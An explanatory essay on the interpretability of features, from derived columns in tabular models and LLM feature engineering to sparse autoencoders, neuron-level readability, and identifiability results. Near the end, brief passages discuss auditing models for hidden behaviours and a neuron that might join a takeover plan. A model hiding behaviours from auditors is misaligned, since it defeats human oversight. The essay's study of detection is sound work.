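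Their own field work shows that features built by people can still confuse users. In child welfare screening, social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. The score came from a linear model, one of the easiest kinds to explain, with more than 400 hand-built features. When the researchers showed screeners how much each feature contributed, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. Screeners were confused by wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and couldn't see why food aid to the family should matter. One expert objected that the model treated missing birth dates for two parents as a sign of lower risk. The feature was understandable, but nobody could explain its effect. An objection like this is a good reason to investigate how the records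 were created, though experts can also be wrong about which features predict an outcome.

The researchers worked with six clinicians, who averaged 17.5 years' experience, on predicting complications from cardiac surgery. The clinicians found some aggregated features harder to interpret than the original signals. An average heart rate of 80, for example, can come from a steady 80 or from an hour at 60 followed by an hour at 100. The remedy was to show the original trace beside the feature. Aggregation isn't always harmful, though. For the overloaded child welfare screeners, Zytek and colleagues suggest combining separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total.

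These cases are reports from practice, not controlled comparisons, and the groups of experts were small. But the child welfare features caused trouble even though people had written them and described them in plain language. Formulas from an automated search usually have no human author and no plain-language description.

### Asking people to rate a feature

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that scores how understandable each feature is. The researchers revised a draft using experts, focus groups and a pilot study, then recruited 1,440 people. Each person rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, including BMI, total cholesterol and credit score. The researchers used half of the participants' responses to group the questions and the other half to check the grouping.

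The final scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Five of the numerical statements are about comprehension, such as whether the person could tell a high value from a low one. The other three are about whether the feature should influence the outcome, is important, and is fair to use. The average therefore mixes understanding with approval, so the two parts are worth reporting separately. For example, someone who gives 5 to every comprehension statement and 1 to the other three averages 3.5, the same as someone who averages 2.6 on comprehension and gives 5 to the rest.

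The scale also measures how well people *think* they understand a feature. The one user study in Zytek and colleagues' review used a more objective test: 35 people received a feature's definition and formula and had to calculate its value on new data. But people could pass that test for age divided by distance without knowing what it means. A stricter test would be to describe new patients in ordinary words and have people rank them by the feature without calculating. Most people could make a fair attempt at this for BMI.

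Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used scores from this questionnaire to choose features. They worked with two datasets, one for predicting which of 7,043 telecoms customers would leave and one for predicting which of 55,692 people smoked. About 30 people rated each feature. The researchers ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and kept the top nine for telecoms and the top eight for smoking. From these they took the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained another forest on the five most informative features, whatever their questionnaire scores.

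| Dataset | How the five features were chosen | Mean understandability | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Most informative | 3.96 | 75.35% |
| Telecoms | Informative and understandable | 4.16 | 75.25% |
| Smoking | Most informative | 3.54 | 75.40% |
| Smoking | Informative and understandable | 3.79 | 75.54% |

Preferring understandable features barely reduced balanced accuracy here, which is the average of the success rates on the two classes. In the smoking data, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, a substance in the blood. Limiting the model to five features had a larger effect in that data. A forest with all 24 features had a balanced accuracy of 83.1%, about 7.5 percentage points more than either small model. The limit caused no such loss in the telecoms data, where the full set reached 73.3%. The comparisons with the full sets are rough, because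 the researchers tuned only the small models.

They then generated a short written explanation for each of several predictions, and 60 people chose between pairs of them. People preferred the explanation with more understandable features in 185 of 300 telecoms choices and 200 of 300 smoking choices. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated chance of preferring it was 64.5% for telecoms and about 71.5% for smoking. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two results are compatible because a direct choice is more sensitive to small differences, but they suggest that the benefit is modest. Rossberg and colleagues didn't test whether people drew correct conclusions from the explanations. They also used existing columns, not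 formulas from a search, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for derived features.

### Letting a language model propose the columns

An ordinary formula search ignores what the columns are called. A language model can use their names and descriptions, so it may propose weight divided by height squared because people already use that quantity. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, compared 15 methods built on this idea and found that they share a loop:

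1. A program writes a prompt that describes the prediction task and the columns, often with summary statistics, a few example rows and earlier features with their scores.
2. The language model proposes a new feature, as code, as a formula or in words.
3. The program calculates the feature, trains a prediction model with it and measures the error on validation rows.
4. The program keeps or discards the feature, adds the result to the next prompt and starts again.

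Eight of the 15 methods keep a feature as soon as it reduces the validation error. Others explore several paths at once. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) maintains separate pools of successful programs and shows the model some of the best as examples to improve on. It prompts the model to reason step by step about why each feature is relevant, and to produce complex features because language models tend to produce simple ones.

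Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, measured this tendency. They gave four models a list of 21 operators and collected 27,000 proposals across 27 tables. GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication 32% of the time, and five operators accounted for almost 94% of its choices. OpenFE, the search program described earlier that doesn't use a language model, needed ten operators to reach 90%, and the one it used most ranks values within groups. The bias towards simple operators disappeared when the researchers replaced the operators' names with numbers, so the order of the list didn't cause it.

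OpenFE's features improved predictions on 21 of the 27 tables, compared with 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 6 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both language models' features made predictions worse on average, although the loop had accepted only features that improved the validation score. Two smaller language models were less biased toward simple operators, and their features produced slight average gains. All four language models are old. A bias toward simple operators isn't purely a fault if people have to read the results, but the product of two columns doesn't necessarily represent a concept.

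Some of a model's apparent skill may also be memory, because it may have seen the best features during training. Public tables and their published solutions are all over the internet. Küken and colleagues checked for this by asking each model to continue rows from a table, fill in missing values or produce the start of the next row. They excluded a table if any model succeeded in at least half of the 25 attempts at any test, which removed 8 of the 35 tables. On a well-known table about cars, GPT-4o-mini reproduced the next row 23 times out of 25.

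Passing these tests doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen a table before. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that the tests miss contamination in smaller and open models. It proposes multiple-choice quizzes that mix original rows with altered ones, and compares the model's answers with those of simple non-neural methods, since a model might also pick the right row from general knowledge of the subject. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found that five papers on language models for tables had used public datasets without checking for contamination. It also cites evidence that the effect appears where column names or categories have clear meanings, which is also where a language model should be most useful for building features. Renaming the columns can't show whether a model is relying on memory or legitimate knowledge, because it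 removes the cues for both. Data collected after the model's training is a better test.

In the newest comparisons, gains on validation data are much larger than real gains. In Hao and colleagues' trial, mostly with GPT-4o, one method raised average accuracy on classification tables by 3.55 percentage points on validation rows but only 0.73 on test rows. When they gave the same features to a system that tunes and combines many kinds of models, accuracy fell by 0.32 points. Autofeat, an older program that doesn't use a language model, produced the largest average gain with that system, 0.31 points, but it didn't help on regression tables.

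*SymbolLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by running a formula search first and then using a language model to turn the results into named features with a rationale. In the main test, accuracy rose from 80.79% to 81.27% on one table and fell from 77.03% to 77.00% on another, though the error on one regression table fell by about a tenth. Stronger language models produced better features. The main experiments measured prediction and cost, so the claim that the features are easier to interpret still needs to be tested with readers.

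*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) extends the loop to free text, such as Kickstarter project descriptions. The language model derives categories from the text and receives a description in words of the prediction model's mistakes. These categories ranked highest in feature importance, and combining them with two standard numerical representations of text worked better than any smaller combination. A category such as "confident tone" is easy to read, but users can't recalculate it from a formula. People would have to label some of the same texts independently to check whether the category means what it appears to mean.

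### A good story for every formula

A language model can give a sensible reason for almost any feature, including one that arose by chance. For age divided by distance, it might write that older patients who live nearby return sooner because they are frail and the journey is easy. If the correlation had the opposite sign, it could write just as plausibly that they return less often because nearby patients get better follow-up care.

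Suppose a language model proposes 100 features, of which 10 are real. A test that passes 80% of real features and 5% of the others will pass, on average, 8 real features and 4.5 others, so 36% of the features that pass are due to chance. Suppose a reviewer then rejects any feature without a convincing rationale, and the model writes a convincing one nine times out of ten, whether or not the feature is real. On average, 7.2 real features and 4.05 others remain, so the share due to chance is still 36%, even though every remaining feature has a convincing rationale.

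Küken and colleagues' prompt required a reason for every proposal, so the features that passed validation and then harmed predictions on new data came with reasons too. Names create the same problem. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a weighted symptom score called "Infection_Exposure_Risk". A reader may take this as a measurement of exposure, when the name is only a hypothesis about what the formula captures. (Labels that language models write for features of neural networks have a similar weakness.)

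A rationale is useful when it leads to a prediction that could fail. Before looking at the outcome, the analyst can predict which way the effect should go, in which patients it should be strongest and where it should vanish, then check these predictions on fresh rows. If frailty explains the example, the effect should shrink among fit older patients. The analyst can also mix in formulas known to be worthless and ask experts to rate the rationales for all the formulas without knowing which ones are worthless. If the rationales for the worthless formulas get equally good ratings, the rationales are no evidence that a feature is real.

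### Explaining a refusal of credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes took effect on 21 July and concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, so the duty to give reasons remains. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) explains that the Bureau now holds that the Act doesn't authorise claims based on disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. That removes one legal reason for lenders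 to find out what a derived feature's obscure formula stands for.

Rossberg and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that their "income" and "character" were too low. The applicant can understand the first reason but can only guess at the second. Debt divided by income is easy to explain, because "your debts are too high for your income" describes a familiar situation, but other derived ratios can be as unclear as "character". Suppose a model refuses an applicant because years of credit history divided by recent credit applications is below 5. The applicant has seven years of history and two recent applications, which gives 3.5. One fewer application would raise it to 7, and three more years of history would raise it to 5.

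The lender could therefore blame either the short history or the number of applications. If a typical successful applicant has twelve years and two applications, the short history stands out. If the typical figures are seven years and one application, the extra application stands out. The formula doesn't settle which comparison is right, and the applicant would respond differently to each reason. A lender can avoid the problem by leaving the two columns separate, and should at least measure how much predictive performance that would lose. The loss may be tiny, as it would have been for logistic regression on the credit-card default data that Overman and colleagues tested.

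## Choosing which parts of a neural network to read as features

A derived column has a formula that people can debate, but a neural network produces only activations, often thousands in each layer. Someone has to decide how to divide these into features before checking whether any of them means anything. The main candidates are single neurons, directions found with labelled examples, and the latents, or learned variables, of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

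### What each choice assumes

Reading single neurons needs no setup and leaves nothing out, because the network itself computes with them. This approach assumes that training tends to give each neuron a role people can recognise. There is some reason to expect this, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own weighted sum of inputs, which sets neurons apart from arbitrary mixtures of them. Researchers call such a set of variables a privileged basis. Language models also keep a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. There is less reason to expect a single entry in that total to mean anything.

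The simplest way to find a direction from labelled texts is to average the activations over texts that contain the concept, then subtract the average over texts that don't. If two neurons average (0.9, 0.2) with the concept and (0.1, 0.4) without it, the direction is (0.8, −0.2). A probe also finds a direction, but its weights are adjusted to separate the two groups as well as possible. Both methods depend on people already knowing which concept they want and having examples that differ in little else. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a probe can almost always separate 200 labelled texts perfectly, even when the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new texts counts as evidence.

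An SAE is based on the assumption that the activations for any input are the sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers don't need labels or a list of concepts to use one, but they have to train a second network, accept some error in its reconstruction of the activations, and work out what thousands or even millions of latents mean. This work is only worthwhile if the neurons are hard to interpret, and superposition is the usual explanation for why they would be.

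### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could store three concepts as arrows of length 1, drawn 120° apart from the origin of a graph with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. The arrow for snow points right, to (1, 0). The arrow for violins points up and to the left, to (−0.5, 0.87), and the arrow for taxes points down and to the left, to (−0.5, −0.87).

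The two activations are the coordinates of the present concept's arrow or, if several concepts are present, of the sum of their arrows. A later layer reads a concept back by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow, adding the products and changing a negative total to zero.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Snow reading | Violin reading | Tax reading |
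|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow and violin | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This arrangement works perfectly for one concept at a time, but two concepts together come out at half strength, and three cancel out. It therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, but that share rises to about a third if each appears in 30% of inputs.

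A larger layer, with 4,096 dimensions, could hold far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference, because the overlap between two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the drawing (ignoring the sign). *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a tiny network to store 400 features with only 30 neurons, which required some strategy of this kind.

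Both neurons in the drawing are polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to all three concepts and neuron 2 to violins and taxes. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that there is superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises. Suppose the network stores only two concepts, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each concept without interference, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Rotating the axes by 45° would give two variables that each represent one concept.

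### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the arrows from the activations alone. Write x for the list of d activations that the original network produces for one input. The SAE has m latents, where m is usually several times larger than d, and processes the input in two steps:

1. The encoder computes f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c). Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are lists of learned constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The result f is a list of m latent values.
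2. The decoder computes x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ. Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts all these weights, constants and directions to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ.

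Without the penalty, training would not favour meaningful latent values over others that reconstruct the input equally well. For example, if the SAE has already learned the three arrows in the drawing as its directions, latent values of (1, 0, 0) for snow, violins and taxes reconstruct the snow input (1, 0) exactly. But so do (2, 1, 1), because the violin and tax arrows together cancel one unit of snow. The penalty is λ for (1, 0, 0) and 4λ for (2, 1, 1), so training favours the first, in which only snow is present.

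The penalty also shrinks the latent values. If a single latent reconstructs a pattern of strength s along its own direction, training minimises (s − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's value and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best value is f = s − λ/2, so with s = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 instead of 1. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latent values for each input. If the values are 2.1, 1.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 2, the SAE keeps 2.1 and 1.8 and sets the others to zero. A fixed k gives a full stop as many latents as a dense technical phrase, so some variants instead limit the average number of latents per input over a batch.

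Sparsity is only a stand-in for meaning. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and nearly always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activations with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favors merging the two concepts.

SAEs can also divide concepts in awkward ways. A larger SAE may have latents for particular breeds where a smaller one has a single latent for dogs. In absorption, a latent for dogs fails to activate on poodles because a latent for poodles already accounts for them. Someone who looked only at the dog latent's strongest examples would label it "dogs" and not notice that it fails on poodles. The researcher's choices of the number of latents and the strength of the sparsity limit determine how finely an SAE divides concepts.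 The latents can also change from one training run to the next.

Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the analysis. Anthropic first showed that SAEs could find readable features in a small one-layer model, and in May 2024 it reported extending the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. But reconstructions of large models' activations lost a lot. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, yet when its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq called this the best result he knew of and guessed that the figure for most SAEs was between 1% and 10%. He added that even a good score wouldn't show that the latents are real or useful, because the network's own neurons give a perfect reconstruction.

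### SAEs against simpler methods

In 2025 several teams tested SAEs on practical tasks, and simpler methods usually did better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two of these comparisons as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on sparse probing, in which a classifier reads only a few latents. They chose difficult conditions in which a set of ready-made concepts ought to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and new data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods didn't consistently improve its results.

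The other comparison was AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers both detecting concepts and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method tested. For detection, one of the best methods was simply to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

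Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE latents, including on kinds of prompts absent from training. This was a serious disappointment because a classifier that uses only meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in its training data. The team gave SAEs lower priority afterwards.

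Defenders of SAEs had two good replies. Peng and colleagues argued that these tests specify the concept in advance, which favours methods that learn from labels, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label. On steering, Arad and colleagues found that many latents activate on a concept but have little effect on the model's output. When they selected latents by that effect, SAEs became competitive with methods trained on labels. Someone who wants to detect a known concept and has labelled examples should still start with a probe, and use an SAE only if it improves on the probe on new data.

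### Concepts that form curves

All three choices treat a concept as one number that rises and falls, but some concepts don't fit this description. In some language models, for example, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Such a shape, whether a curve or a surface, is called a manifold.

Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher finds the direction that points to Monday. Monday scores 1 on it, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. This direction is real and predictive, but it can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Steering with it also goes wrong, because the midpoint of the straight line from Thursday to Monday is close to the centre of the circle, where there is no day.

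An SAE can capture such a circle in two ways. It can use a few latents whose directions together span the whole plane. Three latents arranged like the arrows for snow, violins and taxes would be enough, since every point on the circle is some combination of them. Or it can divide the circle among many latents, each of which activates only on one stretch, such as the days around Monday. Trained SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, which splits the circle into fragments that follow neither pattern cleanly. Someone who examines latents one at a time will therefore rarely notice the circle and may name each fragment separately. To find the circle, they have to search for groups of latents that belong together.

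Features with several dimensions needn't undermine the whole approach. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that whether features are one-dimensional matters less than whether they combine linearly, meaning that the activations for two concepts together are the sum of the activations for each. Researchers could adapt most existing methods to multidimensional features, but they would have to start again if features didn't combine linearly.

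### Are single neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers were largely mistaken in thinking that neurons were hopelessly mixed, the belief that made SAEs popular. A neuron in a modern language model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

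Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons generalising in steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples would think them unrelated. In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings from web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

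Cammarata also tested the idea on image networks. If superposition caused the confusion, small networks should mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons. He trained versions of an improved Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same training data and number of neurons.

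Superposition also requires a later layer to read the overlapping concepts back. The best-known example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover that circuit, now says that nothing later in the network reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The later figure of 90% is not directly comparable, as thezvi notes, because both the model and the methods changed. For GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% is too large to be chance, but better tools and a different standard may both have contributed to it.

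According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and objected mainly that its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata acknowledges that the count of neurons with one job depends on what qualifies as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak a response must be to be ignored, and on whether "ships and technology of that era" counts as one concept. He regards the percentages as a rough guide and thinks the reasons that concepts share a neuron matter more.

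Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look cleaner. In the drawing of snow, violins and taxes, neuron 2 is positive only for violins and negative only for taxes. Neuron 1 is positive only for snow but negative for both violins and taxes. Three of the four poles therefore respond to only one thing, even though this is a textbook case of superposition. A high percentage of clean poles shows that neurons are worth reading, but it doesn't by itself rule out superposition.

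The cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata renamed a V-shape detector, also shows that whether a neuron has one job or several depends on what counts as one job. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision to his essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

### What neurons write and how many it takes

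Researchers can also judge a neuron by its output. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what these additions mean and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

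One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the texts that activate it, this neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatically written description of those texts doesn't mention John, but its output is simple to describe. The 1% figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of occasions rather than neurons and concerns what a neuron adds rather than what activates it. The 1% figure also depends on what counts as related. Whether a program and an apostle with the same name belong to one concept depends on what the reader wants to know.

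Arora and colleagues asked how few features can account for a behaviour, leaving aside what the features mean. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where Llama 3.1 8B must choose between "have" and "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, left the top ones alone and set the others to their average activations. Their measure, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains. For example, if the full model prefers the correct verb by 4.0 points, and by 0.5 points when every neuron is at its average, then chosen neurons that give 3.65 points on their own have a faithfulness of (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9.

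About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, a set as small as the one required when using SAE latents. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they examined each layer's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. This result removes one argument for training an SAE, but it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. In a different task, Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons with recognisable jobs, such as linking a city to its state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

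Explaining everything a model predicts takes far more neurons than choosing a verb. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many specialised blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single kind of role or one that was far more influential than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. (They also tested written descriptions of the neurons.)

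inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model has to keep for each token falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share to keep is 12% instead of 7.8% once the count includes a block that they had left untouched. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete explanation of one predicted word in a large model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of them.

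*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components of the activations gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than single neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's results for newer models, since he blames much of the confusion on early architectures. Whether neurons are the better choice therefore depends on the network.

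Neurons now look like a sensible place to start when nobody has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

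An auditor who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour needs more than this. Nanda's warning about incomplete understanding matters most here, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could have a different role in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The auditor also can't assume that the 2–4% of poles without an explanation are harmless. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 40,000 to 80,000 of them would be unexplained.

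## Checking that the same features come back on a second run

A network's neurons are fixed once it is trained, but an SAE's latents come from a separate training run, and another run may produce different ones. The same is true of any method that learns how to split data into components. Running the method again is therefore a basic check on its features. However, several sets of features can describe the same data equally well, so a feature that doesn't reappear isn't necessarily noise.

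### Two explanations of the same test scores

Suppose that students' verbal skill, a, and numerical skill, b, are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher sees only the scores on two tests, 2a + b and a + 2b. Now define two other quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Here u is overall ability, and v is how much stronger a student is with words than with numbers. Each has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For weighted sums of independent normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so u and v are also independent standard normals. In terms of u and v, the test scores are (3u + v)/√2 and (3u − v)/√2. A student with a = 1.2 and b = 0.4 has u = 1.13 and v = 0.57, and both descriptions give scores of 2.8 and 2.0.

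The scores have the same distribution whichever pair is real, so testing more students can't show which one it is. Both pairs are easy to name, so names don't help either. Rotating the axes by any other angle gives another pair that fits just as well.

The ambiguity largely disappears if the skills aren't normally distributed and the scores are known to be weighted sums of them. Suppose a and b are spread evenly between −1 and 1. When u takes its largest value, 1.41, a and b must both be 1, so v must be 0. u and v are therefore no longer independent, and independent component analysis, a method that looks for independent components, can recover a and b, apart from their order, sign and scale.

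### The impossibility theorem

If the factors can combine in nonlinear ways, the ambiguity returns for every distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) for disentangled representations, in which each learned variable changes with only one underlying factor. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with density p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j).

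The proof reduces the problem to the rotation of normal variables:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate these normal variables so that each new one mixes all the old ones. They remain independent standard normals, as the test-score example showed.
3. Convert the results back to percentiles, then to the distributions of the original factors.

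Two factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, might have the values 0.8 and 0.6. Converting these to a normal distribution gives 0.84 and 0.25, rotating them by 45° gives 0.77 and 0.42, and converting back gives 0.78 and 0.66. If the first factor falls to 0.5 while the second stays at 0.6, the new values become 0.57 and 0.43, so changing one original factor has changed both new ones.

Any observation that depends on the old factors can also be written as a function of the new ones. A method that uses only the observations can't distinguish between the two sets of factors, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that this is true even with unlimited data.

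Choosing between solutions that fit the data equally well requires assumptions about both the method and the data. The method has to favour one solution, and the data have to come from a world where that solution is the true one. Labels can help, and so can groups of examples known to share a factor, the order of events in time, or the chance to interact with the thing studied. For example, in a video of a moving red ball, the position changes while the colour stays the same. Requiring one variable to stay constant within each video rules out variables that mix colour with position.

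SAEs break the tie with their sparsity penalty, but this only leads to the right answer if the network's concepts really do occur sparsely.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how much these preferences help in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

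### How principal components turn random wandering into waves

Each component in principal component analysis (PCA) must capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, so PCA gives one answer, apart from the components' signs and any ties in variance. But that answer can contain structure that the data lack. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's demonstration that smooth signals can produce oscillating components even if nothing in the signals oscillates. A neuroscientist could easily mistake these components for a brain rhythm.

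Random walks show how this happens. In one example, 10,000 unrelated quantities each move up or down at random at each of 1,000 time steps. PCA looks for the curve over time that accounts for the most variance when scaled up or down to fit each quantity. A rapidly wiggling curve fits badly, because each quantity's value is close to its previous one. The best curve drifts slowly from one side of the average to the other, in the shape of half a cosine wave. The second curve must be at right angles to the first, and the slowest such curve is a full wave. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the general formula, in which component k follows cos(πkt/n) at time t out of n. A simulation of this size matched the formula closely.

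For long walks, the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k². The first component therefore accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the total, and the first two account for 76%. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The system appears to move in one direction, turn and come back, although every step was random. A new set of random walks would give the same parabola.

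Small differences in timing can also create components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all carry the same bell-shaped signal, z(t), but were recorded in different sessions. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its response is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The last term contains the slope of the bell, which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down. PCA turns this term into a second component, which a researcher might interpret as a separate response to the start and end of an event, even though there is only one signal.

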